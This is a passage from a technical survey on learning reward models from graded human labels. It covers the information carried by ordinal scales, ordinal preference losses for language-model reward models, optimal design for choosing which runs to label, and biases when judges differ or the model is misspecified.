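The Fisher information of a label about z is the mean square of the derivative of log P(y) with respect to z. Its reciprocal, divided by the number of labels, is the large-sample variance of an estimate of z.

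Let u_i be the probability of a label below i, so u_0 = 0, u_K = 1 and category i has probability p_i = u_(i+1) − u_i. As z increases, each u_i in between changes at the rate −u_i(1 − u_i). Dividing the resulting change in p_i by p_i gives

d log p_i / dz = u_i + u_(i+1) − 1.

Category i thus occupies the stretch from u_i to u_(i+1) of the interval from 0 to 1, and the derivative is twice the midpoint of the stretch minus 1. An infinitely fine scale would show the exact position U in the interval. Since U is uniformly distributed, the information would be the mean of (2U − 1)², which is 1/3. A coarser label shows only the stretch, and this loses the variance within it, p_i²/3 for category i. On average, then,

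**information = (1 − Σ p_i³)/3.**

For K equally likely levels this is (1 − 1/K²)/3.

| Equally likely levels | Information per label | Gain over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | |
| 3 | 0.296 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.320 | 28% |
| 11 | 0.331 | 32% |
| Infinitely many | 0.333 | 33% |

800 labels on four levels give as much information as 1,000 balanced good-or-bad labels, and even the finest scale would need at least 750 labels to match them. Most of the uncertainty comes from noise in the person's impression. A finer scale records that impression more exactly but doesn't reduce the noise.

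The gain is much larger when the binary label is unbalanced. If only 5% of labels are "good", the information is 0.0475, and a label with four balanced levels carries 6.6 times as much. The gain depends on where the extra thresholds lie. Splitting the 5% into three grades of good, with 2%, 2% and 1% of the labels, leaves the information at 0.0475 to three significant figures, whereas splitting the 95% into two equal halves, such as "bad" and "mediocre", raises it to 0.26.

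Runs differ in quality, so no single threshold can be balanced for all of them. With one threshold at 0, the information per label for a run with z = 5 is only 0.0066, and its reciprocal is the curvature constant κ = 150.4 from the first section. With thresholds at −4, 0 and 4, the information is at least 0.18 for every z between −5 and 5, so the reciprocal never exceeds 5.5. To cover a wider range at the same spacing, the number of levels must grow in proportion to the range, while κ for a single threshold grows exponentially. For error bounds, avoiding this exponential growth matters far more than the 25% in the table.

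These values hold for large samples when the thresholds are known. A proof for finite n would have to average over the labels, because the curvature of the loss now depends on the label. For example, if a run with z = 5 gets the unlikely label 0, that label contributes a curvature of only 0.0001.

### Labels as estimates of a population share

Graded labels are also common for comparisons. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the team behind the language model Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. The paper proposes a way to use all four grades.

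Let q be the share of the population that prefers the first of two answers. A person labels the pair with a number Z from a fixed set, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie. The one assumption is *marginal unbiasedness*: the mean of Z for each pair equals q. If q = 0.8, for instance, Z could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The reward model, which predicts a probability P for each pair, then minimises the sum of

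−Z log P − (1 − Z) log(1 − P).

This loss is linear in Z, so all unbiased scales have the same expected loss for any given reward model.

To compare scales, Liu and colleagues call a label Z a *hierarchical expectation* of a coarser label Z′ if the two can be paired so that the mean of Z′ given Z is Z. Z′ is then Z plus noise that averages to zero. Every unbiased label is a hierarchical expectation of a binary label, because flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability Z and on 0 otherwise gives a binary label whose mean given Z is Z.

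Their main theorem states that the *Rademacher complexity* is never higher with Z than with Z′. This complexity measures how closely the losses of some candidate model can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs, and a high value means more room for overfitting. For a fixed pattern of signs, the best match is a maximum over functions that are linear in the labels, so it is convex in the labels. By Jensen's inequality, adding mean-zero noise to the labels cannot lower its expected value.

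The theorem compares upper bounds on the fitted model's expected excess loss, which is at most twice the complexity. It does not give the size of the reduction, and the actual error can increase. For example, suppose q = 0.8 as above and there are only two candidate models, one predicting the correct 0.8 and the other 0.3. With a single binary label, the fit picks the wrong model when the label is 0, which has probability 0.2. With a single three-level label, a tie has a loss of 0.92 under the correct model and 0.78 under the wrong one, so the fit is wrong with probability 0.4. This reversal is a small-sample effect. With two labels, the fit is wrong with probability 0.36 for binary labels and 0.16 for three-level labels.

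In large samples with a correct model, finer labels reduce the error, because the variance of the fitted weights is proportional to the label variance if q is similar for all pairs. At q = 0.8, the variance of a binary label is 0.16. If people use only the two levels nearest to q, the variance is 0.06 with three levels and 0.01 with the five levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Going from binary labels to five levels therefore reduces the variance 16-fold, whereas in the cumulative logit model no scale gives more than a third more information than a balanced binary label.

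The two results differ because the cumulative model assumes that people report their own noisy impression, whereas a variance of 0.01 requires each person to know roughly what share of the population would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the first answer. If people grade their own impression, the labels are generally biased. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1 and a true reward difference of 2, q is 0.88 but the mean of Z is 0.84, so the estimated difference is 1.67.

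The experiments used labels generated by a large existing reward model to train two small language models. The simulated judges always used the two levels nearest to q, which is the most favourable case. After training on binary labels, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose the better answer in 76.7% of cases on RewardBench, a public test set. Its accuracy rose to 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact shares. On held-out pairs from the training source, accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.8% for all four types of label, a range about as wide as the standard deviation between runs.

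A second experiment fixed the number of labelled pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

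Including some ties helps on pairs from the same source, but the effect on RewardBench is inconsistent. Ties more clearly reduce overconfidence. For Gemma, the log-loss against the true shares fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. In this simulation, an untied label never contradicts the model that generated it, so without ties the training loss keeps falling as the fitted rewards grow, as with separable data. When every label is a tie, a constant reward is optimal, and the log-loss was 0.693, the value for predicting 0.5 every time.

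### Learned thresholds and learned ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the cumulative logit model to the difference in reward between two answers. They use HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people grade pairs of answers on seven levels from −3 to 3, and learn the model's six thresholds from the data together with the reward. Earlier methods adapt the binary loss by hand, for example by requiring a larger reward difference for a stronger preference or by giving strong preferences more weight. If swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the label, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero, which leaves three to learn.

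The paper proves that the fit has no finite optimum if some choice of rewards and thresholds places every training pair in its correct interval, for the same reason as with separable data. Its remedy is a penalty on the squared thresholds, but this is not always enough. If a feature varies only among pairs with the label 3 and always favours the preferred answer, increasing its weight always improves the fit, even with the thresholds fixed. Preventing this also requires a penalty or a bound on the weights.

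In the experiments, the symmetric version averaged 78.5% on RewardBench across three language models and both datasets, compared with 76.8% for the best of three older, hand-adjusted methods. With a second benchmark included, the symmetric version beat all three methods in only seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

The ordinal model was better at predicting the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%, though elsewhere the paper gives 85% within one level. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model achieved at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The paper also reports that the average reward difference on wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller than with the ordinary binary method. That figure is hard to interpret because each model has its own reward scale and the threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's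 scale small.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered categories in the reward model rather than in the labels. People only say which of two answers is better. The model gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9, taken from a language model's probabilities for the nine digits. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other. An answer's reward is the mean of its distribution.

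The paper presents the spread of the distribution as a measure of uncertainty or of disagreement between judges, but the loss does not guarantee this, because it counts equal ratings as a failure whichever answer the judge prefers. Suppose judges are evenly split between two answers. Giving both answers the same uniform distribution gives each preference a probability of only 0.44. Each probability reaches 0.5, the best possible value, if one answer always gets a 5 and the other gets a 1 or a 9 with equal probability. The two answers then have very different spreads, although nothing in the data distinguishes them.

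A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 130,000 comparisons averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best earlier result it was compared with. Training the same model with the ordinary binary loss lowered its score by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the ordered ratings account for only part of the lead.

A variant adds coarse quality labels and steers good answers towards ratings of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. The 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy hardly changed, at 73.9%, but its calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

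### Ratings of whole runs

In *rating-based reinforcement learning*, a person rates one run or clip at a time, as in the setting of Elahi and colleagues. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe the original method, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024. A network predicts the total reward G of a run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and fixed boundaries B_0 < … < B_K divide this range into levels. The probability of level i is proportional to

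exp(−k(G − B_i)(G − B_(i+1))),

where k is a constant.

This loss can exclude the true reward function, as Kharyal and colleagues argue. They say this happens because it pulls all runs of a level towards the midpoint of the level's interval, or onto a boundary, but they are wrong about the midpoint. Expanding the product gives a term −kG², which is the same for every level and cancels. The remaining logit, k(B_i + B_(i+1))G − kB_iB_(i+1), is linear in G, so the method is a softmax model in which all levels share one direction. For a run at the lowest level, the fit keeps improving until G reaches 0. With three equal intervals and k = 10, the probability of that level is 0.75 at the midpoint and 0.90 at 0.

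Their own method, R4, needs no boundaries. It repeatedly draws one run from each level, ranks the runs by predicted reward, and minimises the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If runs with ratings 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. To make gradient descent possible, R4 uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly when two predictions are close.

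The main theorem assumes noiseless ratings, exact ranks and a model that can represent the true reward. A reward function then minimises the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of rated runs from different levels. A loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs would have the same property. The theorem does not involve n or d and does not cover unrated runs. Exact ranks also make training harder, because wherever the ranks stay exact under small changes in the predictions, the loss is flat and gradient descent cannot make progress. A second theorem allows soft ranks to be off by less than (√(2K) − 2)/(K − 2), which is 0.41 for K = 4 levels.

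For noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues calculate that the best predicted rank of a run is its mean rating, so R4 should recover the right order whenever the mean ratings are in that order. They leave out the effect of drawing one run from each level, which can change the answer. Suppose that runs of type A are rated 0 in 98% of cases and 2 otherwise, while runs of type B are always rated 1. Every draw then contains an A rated 0, a B rated 1 and an A rated 2, however rare the last kind is. If runs of the same type have identical features, the total squared error is 3.5 when A ranks above B, 3.5 when B ranks above A, and 2 when all three tie. R4 therefore gives both types the same reward, although their mean ratings are 0.04 for A and 1 for B.

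With simulated ratings, R4 led to faster learning or better final performance than the older rating method on all three tasks with a fixed dataset. When the learner collected ratings during training, R4 achieved significantly higher final rewards than the older method and three comparison-based methods on four of six tasks.

In a user study, eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both, and chose their own number of rating levels, from 4 to 12. For each person and task, Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 of the ratings. On the hopping task, policies trained with R4 averaged a reward of 1,410, compared with 724 for the older method. On the reaching task, where rewards are negative, R4 averaged −27.7 and the older method −44.6. Both differences were statistically significant, and R4 did only slightly worse with human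 ratings than with simulated ones. Participants who completed a workload survey rated their overall workload at 2.05 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Kharyal and colleagues argue for ratings partly because a comparison conveys only one bit. A four-level rating can convey two bits, but by the calculation above it carries at most 25% more information about the latent score than a balanced binary label. The study did not measure how much of R4's advantage comes from the order of the ratings, since the older method also uses that order and the study did not compare R4 with the cumulative logit model.

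## Choosing which trajectories to have judged

Bounds like the one for K-UCBVI divide by the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix, so they assume that the labelled trajectories cover every feature direction. When people have time to label only some of the recorded trajectories, choosing them well can make this assumption true. *Optimal design* is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose them. For linear models, it requires no labels because the features are known in advance. Worked numbers below are original calculations unless a named paper reports them.

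### One design for two goals

A *design* π gives each available trajectory τ a share π(τ) of the n labels. Its design matrix is S = Σ_τ π(τ)φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ, and the *uncertainty* of a trajectory is φᵀS⁻¹φ. If category probabilities vary little, its fitted score has a standard error of √(Var(y) φᵀS⁻¹φ/n), as in the analysis of fixed data. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest uncertainty among the available trajectories. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of S, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.

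Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solutions, and that the largest uncertainty at those solutions is exactly d. The largest uncertainty can't be below d because, for every design, the average uncertainty of the labelled trajectories is trace(S⁻¹S) = d. Moving a small share of the labels to a trajectory τ changes log det S at the rate φᵀS⁻¹φ − d. At a D-optimal design, no such move can increase the determinant, so no trajectory has an uncertainty above d.

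The standard error of every trajectory's score is therefore at most √(Var(y)d/n). With an arbitrary selection, √(Var(y)d/n) is only the root-mean-square error over the labelled trajectories.

The design also keeps the smallest eigenvalue λ of S away from zero. If v is a unit eigenvector for λ, a trajectory with features φ has uncertainty at least (v·φ)²/λ. Since the uncertainty is at most d, λ is at least (v·φ)²/d for every available trajectory. If some trajectory has a feature vector of length 1 in the direction v, λ equals 1/d, the largest possible value.

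### An example with two features

Suppose there are 100,000 recorded runs of three kinds, and people score 1,000 of them on a four-level scale. The four scores are about equally likely, so the label variance is about 1.25.

| Kind of run | Features | Share of runs | Uncertainty, random labelling | Uncertainty, optimal design | Standard error, random labelling | Standard error, optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
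| A | (0.9, 0) | 98% | 1.02 | 2.00 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| B | (0, 0.9) | 1% | 69.3 | 2.00 | 0.294 | 0.050 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 1% | 31.0 | 1.78 | 0.197 | 0.047 |

The optimal design labels 500 runs of kind A, 500 of kind B and none of kind C, because C's features are a combination of those of A and B. Random labelling would need about 35,000 labels to reduce the standard error for B to 0.050. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.012 for random labelling and 0.405 for the optimal design.

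The usual way to compute a design is the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, which repeatedly moves some of the labels to the trajectory with the largest uncertainty. If it starts from the shares in the table, its first step moves 49% of the labels to B, which reduces the largest uncertainty from 69.3 to 2.00.

This design minimizes the worst-case uncertainty rather than the average. Averaged over all recorded runs, the uncertainty is 2.00 with either method. Giving 89% of the labels to A and 11% to B lowers the average to 1.24, but the uncertainty of B is then 9.1. The even split is safer if a policy may later produce many runs of kind B.

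### Comparisons between answers

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply this idea to comparisons between a language model's answers. The pool contains several answers to each prompt, and the design chooses n pairs, each pair drawn from a single prompt's answers. After people compare the pairs, the learner picks the answer with the highest fitted reward for each prompt. If the features and the true weights have length at most 1 and n is at least d², the loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the radius of the confidence ellipsoid and the other from the largest uncertainty, √(d/n).

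Scheid and colleagues also prove that, for d ≥ 16, every method has a worst-case loss of at least de^(−5)/(4√n), so the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the upper bound are large. With d = 7, n = 6,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 8.6, although no loss can exceed 2. It falls below 2 after about 150,000 comparisons.

Good coverage also removes the need for pessimism. In the counterexample of Zhu and colleagues, almost all the data compared a₁ with a₂, and the greedy policy lost about 0.27 on average however large n was. An optimal design would instead compare a₁ with a₃ and a₂ with a₄, equally often. With 1,000 comparisons, the greedy policy would then pick the best action, a₄, with probability about 0.92. Otherwise it would almost always pick a₃, so its average loss would be 0.008.

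The whole pool must be available before labelling starts. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method's worst-case loss goes to zero if prompts arrive one at a time and the learner must choose a pair of answers before seeing the next prompt. For example, the answers to every prompt except the last might differ only in their first feature, which leaves one comparison to determine the second feature's weight.

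### Designs for softmax labels

A softmax label carries little information when one category is nearly certain, so the best design depends on the unknown weights. A *locally optimal* design uses a preliminary estimate of the weights instead.

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification*, compute such designs for choices in which a person picks one item from a set of up to m. All items share one weight vector, as in the best-of-m choices of Zhu and colleagues. A set's information is the covariance of its items' features under the estimated choice probabilities. Lee and Oh prove a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem in which, for an optimal design, the trace of S⁻¹ times the information of any set is at most d, where S is now the average information under that design. Some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different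 sets, which is 28 when there are seven features.

Finding those sets is hard because there are about 40 billion ways to choose four items out of 1,000. One of the two proposed solutions turns each Frank–Wolfe step into an integer program, whose solver can stop early and give an upper bound on its distance from the optimum. The other solves a simpler problem in polynomial time, but the largest uncertainty that results can exceed d by a factor of order me^B.

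Because a fixed design does not depend on the labels it collects, the error bound can be sharper as well. The ellipsoid of Scheid and colleagues covers every direction, including those that no answer occupies. Lee and Oh bound the error only for the L items in the pool, which replaces a factor of √d with √(log L) once there are enough data. For 4,096 features and 100,000 items, √d is 64 and √(log L) is 3.4. (The lower bound of Scheid and colleagues still holds, because its worst case can contain exponentially many answers.)

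Lee and Oh use these results to find the set with the highest expected revenue when people may also decline every item. If the best set's expected revenue exceeds the next best's by Δ, this takes on the order of d log L (1/Δ² + κ/Δ) choices, up to further logarithms, plus a warm-up phase that provides the preliminary estimate. For small Δ, the leading term therefore does not depend on the curvature constant κ. However, with seven evenly spread features of length 1, sets of up to four out of 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the warm-up's stopping rule requires at least 4 billion choices.

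For K-category labels, Chen and Biros's algorithm, FIRAL, chooses trajectories to minimise the Fisher information ratio, which controls the excess log-loss (see the section on fixed data). This ratio is an average over the pool, so FIRAL's choices are closer to the 89-to-11 split than to the even one. FIRAL has three steps.

1. People label a small initial set, and a softmax fit to these labels gives preliminary weights.
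2. A convex optimisation gives each unlabelled item a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to the budget b and minimise the ratio.
3. The algorithm picks b whole items, one at a time, so that their information stays as close as possible to that of the weighted design in its worst-covered direction.

The model has D = (K−1)d free parameters. If b is at least (32D + 16√D)/ε², the ratio for the selected items is within a factor 1 + ε of the ratio for the best possible selection. Both ratios use the preliminary weights, and replacing these with the true weights adds another constant to the final guarantee.

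Chen and Biros tested FIRAL on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 50 classes from ImageNet. They reduced each image to 20 or 40 features without using labels. FIRAL's selections led to more accurate classification of the unlabelled images than those of five other methods on all three datasets, but in later rounds on ImageNet its lead over random selection was marginal. Its first 50 ImageNet picks included 37 of the 50 classes, compared with 21 for BAIT, a greedy method with the same objective. BAIT's picks covered fewer classes than random selection would, which would include about 32 on average if the classes were equally common.

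The guarantee doesn't explain these results. For 50 classes and 40 features, D is 1,960, and the guarantee requires more than 63,000 labels even when ε is close to 1, but the algorithm picked 50 images in the first round.

### Spending a small budget on one policy

Learning a good policy does not require accurate rewards for bad runs. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) starts with a fixed set of recorded transitions without rewards and obtains labels for a few of them. Each label is the numerical reward of one transition, which is more detailed feedback than a score for a whole run. The learner fits a linear reward model, uses a pessimistic version of it to fill in the missing rewards, and then computes a policy. The policy's loss is at most the sum of a term that labelling cannot change and a term proportional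 to the root-mean-square uncertainty along the best policy's path.

That path is unknown, so their method, SURE, estimates which transitions matter. For each unlabelled transition, it multiplies a measure of how uncertain the reward is by a measure of how readily the current policy leads from that transition to others that look valuable. It requests a label for the transition with the highest product, refits the model and repeats.

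In an artificial environment with 48 states, eight features and exactly linear rewards, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 90% of the return achieved with all 4,096 transitions labelled, while random labelling needed 68. To reach 95% of that return, SURE again needed 12 and random labelling needed 132. These counts include four random labels at the start. The advantage was smaller with 32 states, where SURE needed 12 labels for both levels and random labelling needed 20 for 90% and 36 for 95%.

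The ratios are less precise than they look. Every reported count is 4 plus a power of two, which suggests that the experiment checked only those budgets. If so, random labelling may have reached the 95% level anywhere between 69 and 132 labels. The labels are also exact rewards, so eight with linearly independent features would determine the whole reward function, while many more noisy human scores would be needed.

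Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule based only on uncertainty, like a D-optimal or G-optimal design. To reach the 95% level in a large maze, this rule needed labels for 2.79% of the states, random labelling needed 2.88%, and SURE needed 0.15%. In a simulated running task with more features, the figures were 2.49%, 7.06% and 0.71% respectively. A design that covers every direction can therefore use most of its labels on states that no good policy visits.

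### When the learner can choose only a policy

All these methods select from items that already exist. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an environment with states, actions and random transitions, a learner can only obtain a new trajectory by choosing a policy and running it. A policy chosen to produce a rare kind of trajectory may seldom do so. Even when the transitions are known, finding the policies whose average features are most uncertain is difficult because it requires maximising a convex function, the same obstacle that Efroni and colleagues met.

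Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search by adding randomness. Their learner draws a random weight vector whose variance is largest in poorly covered directions. It then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that is good for those weights, which tends to produce the kinds of trajectory missing from the data. A person compares one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy. If the random weights are centred on zero, the final policy's loss after N rounds is of order √(κd³/N), up to logarithms. If they are centred on the fitted weights, the regret is of order √(κd³N). The randomness makes these bounds larger by a factor of √d than those for an exact search.

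A second algorithm again uses experimental design, this time to choose which trajectories people judge, since the learner cannot choose which ones occur. It collects unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a fixed factor, then repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if people had judged every pair once. People can judge each batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only as d log N.

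Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that this changes the regret bound only by a constant factor. They don't prove that it saves labels in the worst case, and they cite a result that regret of order √N can require a number of comparisons proportional to N. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences generated from the true reward, the variant with optimal design needed far fewer comparisons and performed best of the three they tested.

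When the transitions are known and the set of policies is small enough to search, the learner can also choose directly how often to run each policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an *E-optimal* design, which maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the expected design matrix. The learner runs this mixture of policies before it tries to maximise reward, so the later regret bound needs no separate assumption about coverage. With seven features, one label per run and 95% confidence, this first phase takes at least 10,000 episodes.

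### How often to ask within an episode

A person can also judge parts of an episode. Liu, Wang and their co-authors divide each episode of H steps into J equal segments and collect one label per segment. Each step's reward is linear in the step's features and lies between −r and r. They measure regret in total reward rather than in the probability of a good label, so the best policy needs no memory of earlier steps.

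If the labels are good-or-bad, with probability μ(segment reward), every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

**e^(Hr/(2J)) d√(NJ)**

once N is large enough. The exponential factor appears because the reward of a long segment can be so high that its label is almost certain. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm whose upper bound contains the same exponential factor, multiplied by a confidence radius like the one in the result of Chatterji and colleagues.

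More labels per episode do not always lower this bound, because of the factor √J. The next table leaves out d and the number of episodes or labels, and uses H = 50 and r = 0.5. Its last column compares the average loss per episode for a fixed total number of labels, so more labels per episode mean fewer episodes.

| Labels per episode, J | Regret factor for a fixed number of episodes | Loss factor for a fixed number of labels |
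|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268,000 | 268,000 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 60.9 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 34.9 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 41.2 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 64.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra labels. With 25 or more labels, no segment's reward exceeds 1, so the labels are no longer nearly certain, and shortening the segments further only weakens the signal in each label. The first row is an extreme case because, for d = 7, the theorem applies to a single label per episode only with at least about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes, and its hard example gives every step a reward close to the maximum.

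If each label is instead the noisy sum of the segment's rewards, the regret is of order d√(HN) for every J, up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound. Shorter segments provide more labels, but each label contains less signal, and the two effects cancel. They cancel because, in the model, every step adds its own noise, so the label for a short segment is less noisy than the label for a long one. If the noise came from the judge and were equally large for every label, then for runs whose steps have similar features the information would fall in proportion to 1/J, and one label per run would be best.

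Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose the segment boundaries after it has seen the run. In their upper bound for good-or-bad labels, adapting the boundaries to the features changes only logarithmic factors, and segments of equal length give the smallest bound.

The theorems do not cover scores on K levels, but the curvature argument still applies to them. If the features add up over steps and each step contributes equally to the logit bound s, dividing a run into J segments reduces the bound on κ from Ke^(2s) to Ke^(2s/J). For the table-clearing robot, with K = 4 and s = 2.25, the bound drops from 360 to 38 with two scores per run and to about 10 with five.

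## When judges or features do not fit the model

The bounds so far assume that the softmax model, or its counterpart for comparisons, is true for some choice of weights. In practice, judges differ, and the features may leave out something that judges care about. More labels reduce random error but do not correct a false model. The worked examples and checks below are original calculations unless attributed to a paper.

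### The closest model in relative entropy

For a trajectory with true label probabilities p_i and fitted probabilities p̂_i, the expected loss is −Σ p_i log p̂_i. This is the sum of the label's entropy, which does not depend on the weights, and the *relative entropy* Σ p_i log(p_i/p̂_i), which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. With unlimited labels, the MLE therefore converges to the model with the smallest relative entropy, averaged over the labelled trajectories. If the softmax model is false, this minimum is above zero, and collecting more labels cannot remove the remaining error.

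Suppose the table-clearing robot improves during training. A lenient judge, who uses only the scores 2 and 3, labels most of the early runs. A strict judge, who uses only 0 and 1, labels most of the late ones.

| Kind of run | Lenient judge's mean score | Strict judge's mean score | Share labelled by lenient judge | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Late | 2.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 1.0 |

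Both judges score late runs 0.4 higher than early runs, but late runs score 0.8 lower when the labels are pooled. A softmax model with one feature for each kind of run reproduces the pooled label shares, so it wrongly ranks early runs above late ones. Its relative entropy from the judges' actual label probabilities, averaged over the two judges, is 0.50 for any number of labels n. With 500 labels for each kind of run, the 95% confidence interval for the early runs' lead is 0.69 to 0.91, and more labels only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

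Assigning runs to judges at random solves the problem here. If each judge labels half the runs of each kind, the pooled means are 1.2 and 1.6, in the right order. Another solution is to add a yes-or-no feature for each additional judge, which adds K−1 weights per judge. This works only if the judges' runs overlap, because otherwise you cannot tell from the labels whether a judge is strict or the runs are bad.

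### The limit depends on which runs people label

Suppose that labels are good or bad, and that the robot succeeds with probability 0.2 at low speed, 0.8 at medium speed and 0.5 at high speed. The features are a constant and the speed, coded as 0, 1 and 2, so the fitted logit cannot rise and then fall. If 49.5% of the labelled runs are slow, 49.5% medium and 1% fast, the closest model gives success probabilities of 0.21, 0.78 and 0.98. A learner that uses this model always chooses high speed, so its success probability is 0.3 lower than at medium speed.

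*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the same problem in language models. People compare answers from an initial policy, but training then changes the policy, and the reward model that best fits the old answers is generally not the best fit for the new ones. If the model could represent the true reward exactly, one set of weights would be best for both.

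Ackermann and colleagues use *importance weighting*, which multiplies each label's loss by the probability of the judged answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the initial one. In the speed example, suppose the current policy runs at medium and high speed equally often. Medium runs get a weight of about 1, fast runs 50 and slow runs 0, and the closest model gives the correct success probabilities of 0.8 at medium speed and 0.5 at high speed. But it predicts 0.94 at low speed, so the learner might switch to slow runs next. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes. They report better policies on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, but do not claim that the process always converges to the best policy.

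They also bound the weighted fit's excess loss over the closest model for the current policy. If the loss is at most C and the weights are at most W, the excess is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4W × (Rademacher complexity) + WC√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

This bound holds even if the model is false, but W can be very large. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 5% more probable than the initial policy did, the weight for that pair is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Since the bound is proportional to W, bringing the bound back to its unweighted value would take about 17,000 times as many labels.

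### Judges of differing reliability

Judges may agree on what is good but differ in how consistently they choose it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* by multiplying the reward difference between two answers by a *rationality function* σ(x) of the judge's known characteristics x, such as age and education. The judge then prefers the first answer with probability μ(σ(x) w·(φ_1 − φ_0)). A judge with σ(x) = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative value tends to pick the worse answer.

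Ignoring these differences distorts the fitted rewards. Suppose half the judges have σ = 2 and half have σ = 0.5. When the true reward difference is 1, 75% of them choose the better answer, a logit of 1.11. When the difference is 2, 86% do, and the logit is 1.79 rather than the 2.21 that a linear reward would require. The pooled labels therefore do not fit a linear reward model, even though each judge's labels do.

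The rationality function is also linear in known features, with one coefficient fixed in advance, because otherwise doubling σ and halving w would leave all probabilities unchanged. The loss is convex in either set of parameters when the other is fixed, but generally not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between gradient steps for the two sets. If it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets interact weakly, the total squared error after T iterations is, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n, at most

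ρ^T b² + c log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

where ρ is below 1, b limits the initial error and c is an unspecified constant. The numbers of parameters do not appear because the theorem treats them as fixed.

Liu and colleagues also derive large-sample confidence intervals for the rewards. In simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals for four selected rewards contained the true value in 91.7% to 95.3% of trials.

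They then fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, using 42,306 comparisons and 2,048 features from a pretrained language model. People who were somewhat familiar with language models had a rationality 0.203 higher than the baseline group, with a 95% interval of 0.196 to 0.210. This interval is probably too narrow. The training set contains about 34,000 comparisons, so d²/n is about 124, whereas the classical approximation requires it to be close to zero. The formula also assumes that all comparisons are independent, although each person supplied an average of about 28.

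Their interval for the difference between two rewards also ignores the correlation between the errors in the two fitted rewards, which both use the same fitted weights. It adds the two variances on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. If two answers had identical features, their fitted rewards would be equal, but the formula would still give a wide interval.

The intervals also allow a pessimistic choice among several answers. A separate, larger reward model rated the answers chosen this way above those chosen by the corresponding ordinary rule in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The theorem for this method bounds the loss by the length of the *average* feature vector of the best answers, in a norm based on the Fisher information. This bound cannot hold in general, because the vectors could cancel across prompts and make it zero. Since the rule chooses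 separately for each prompt, the usual argument for pessimism gives a bound with the average of the lengths instead.

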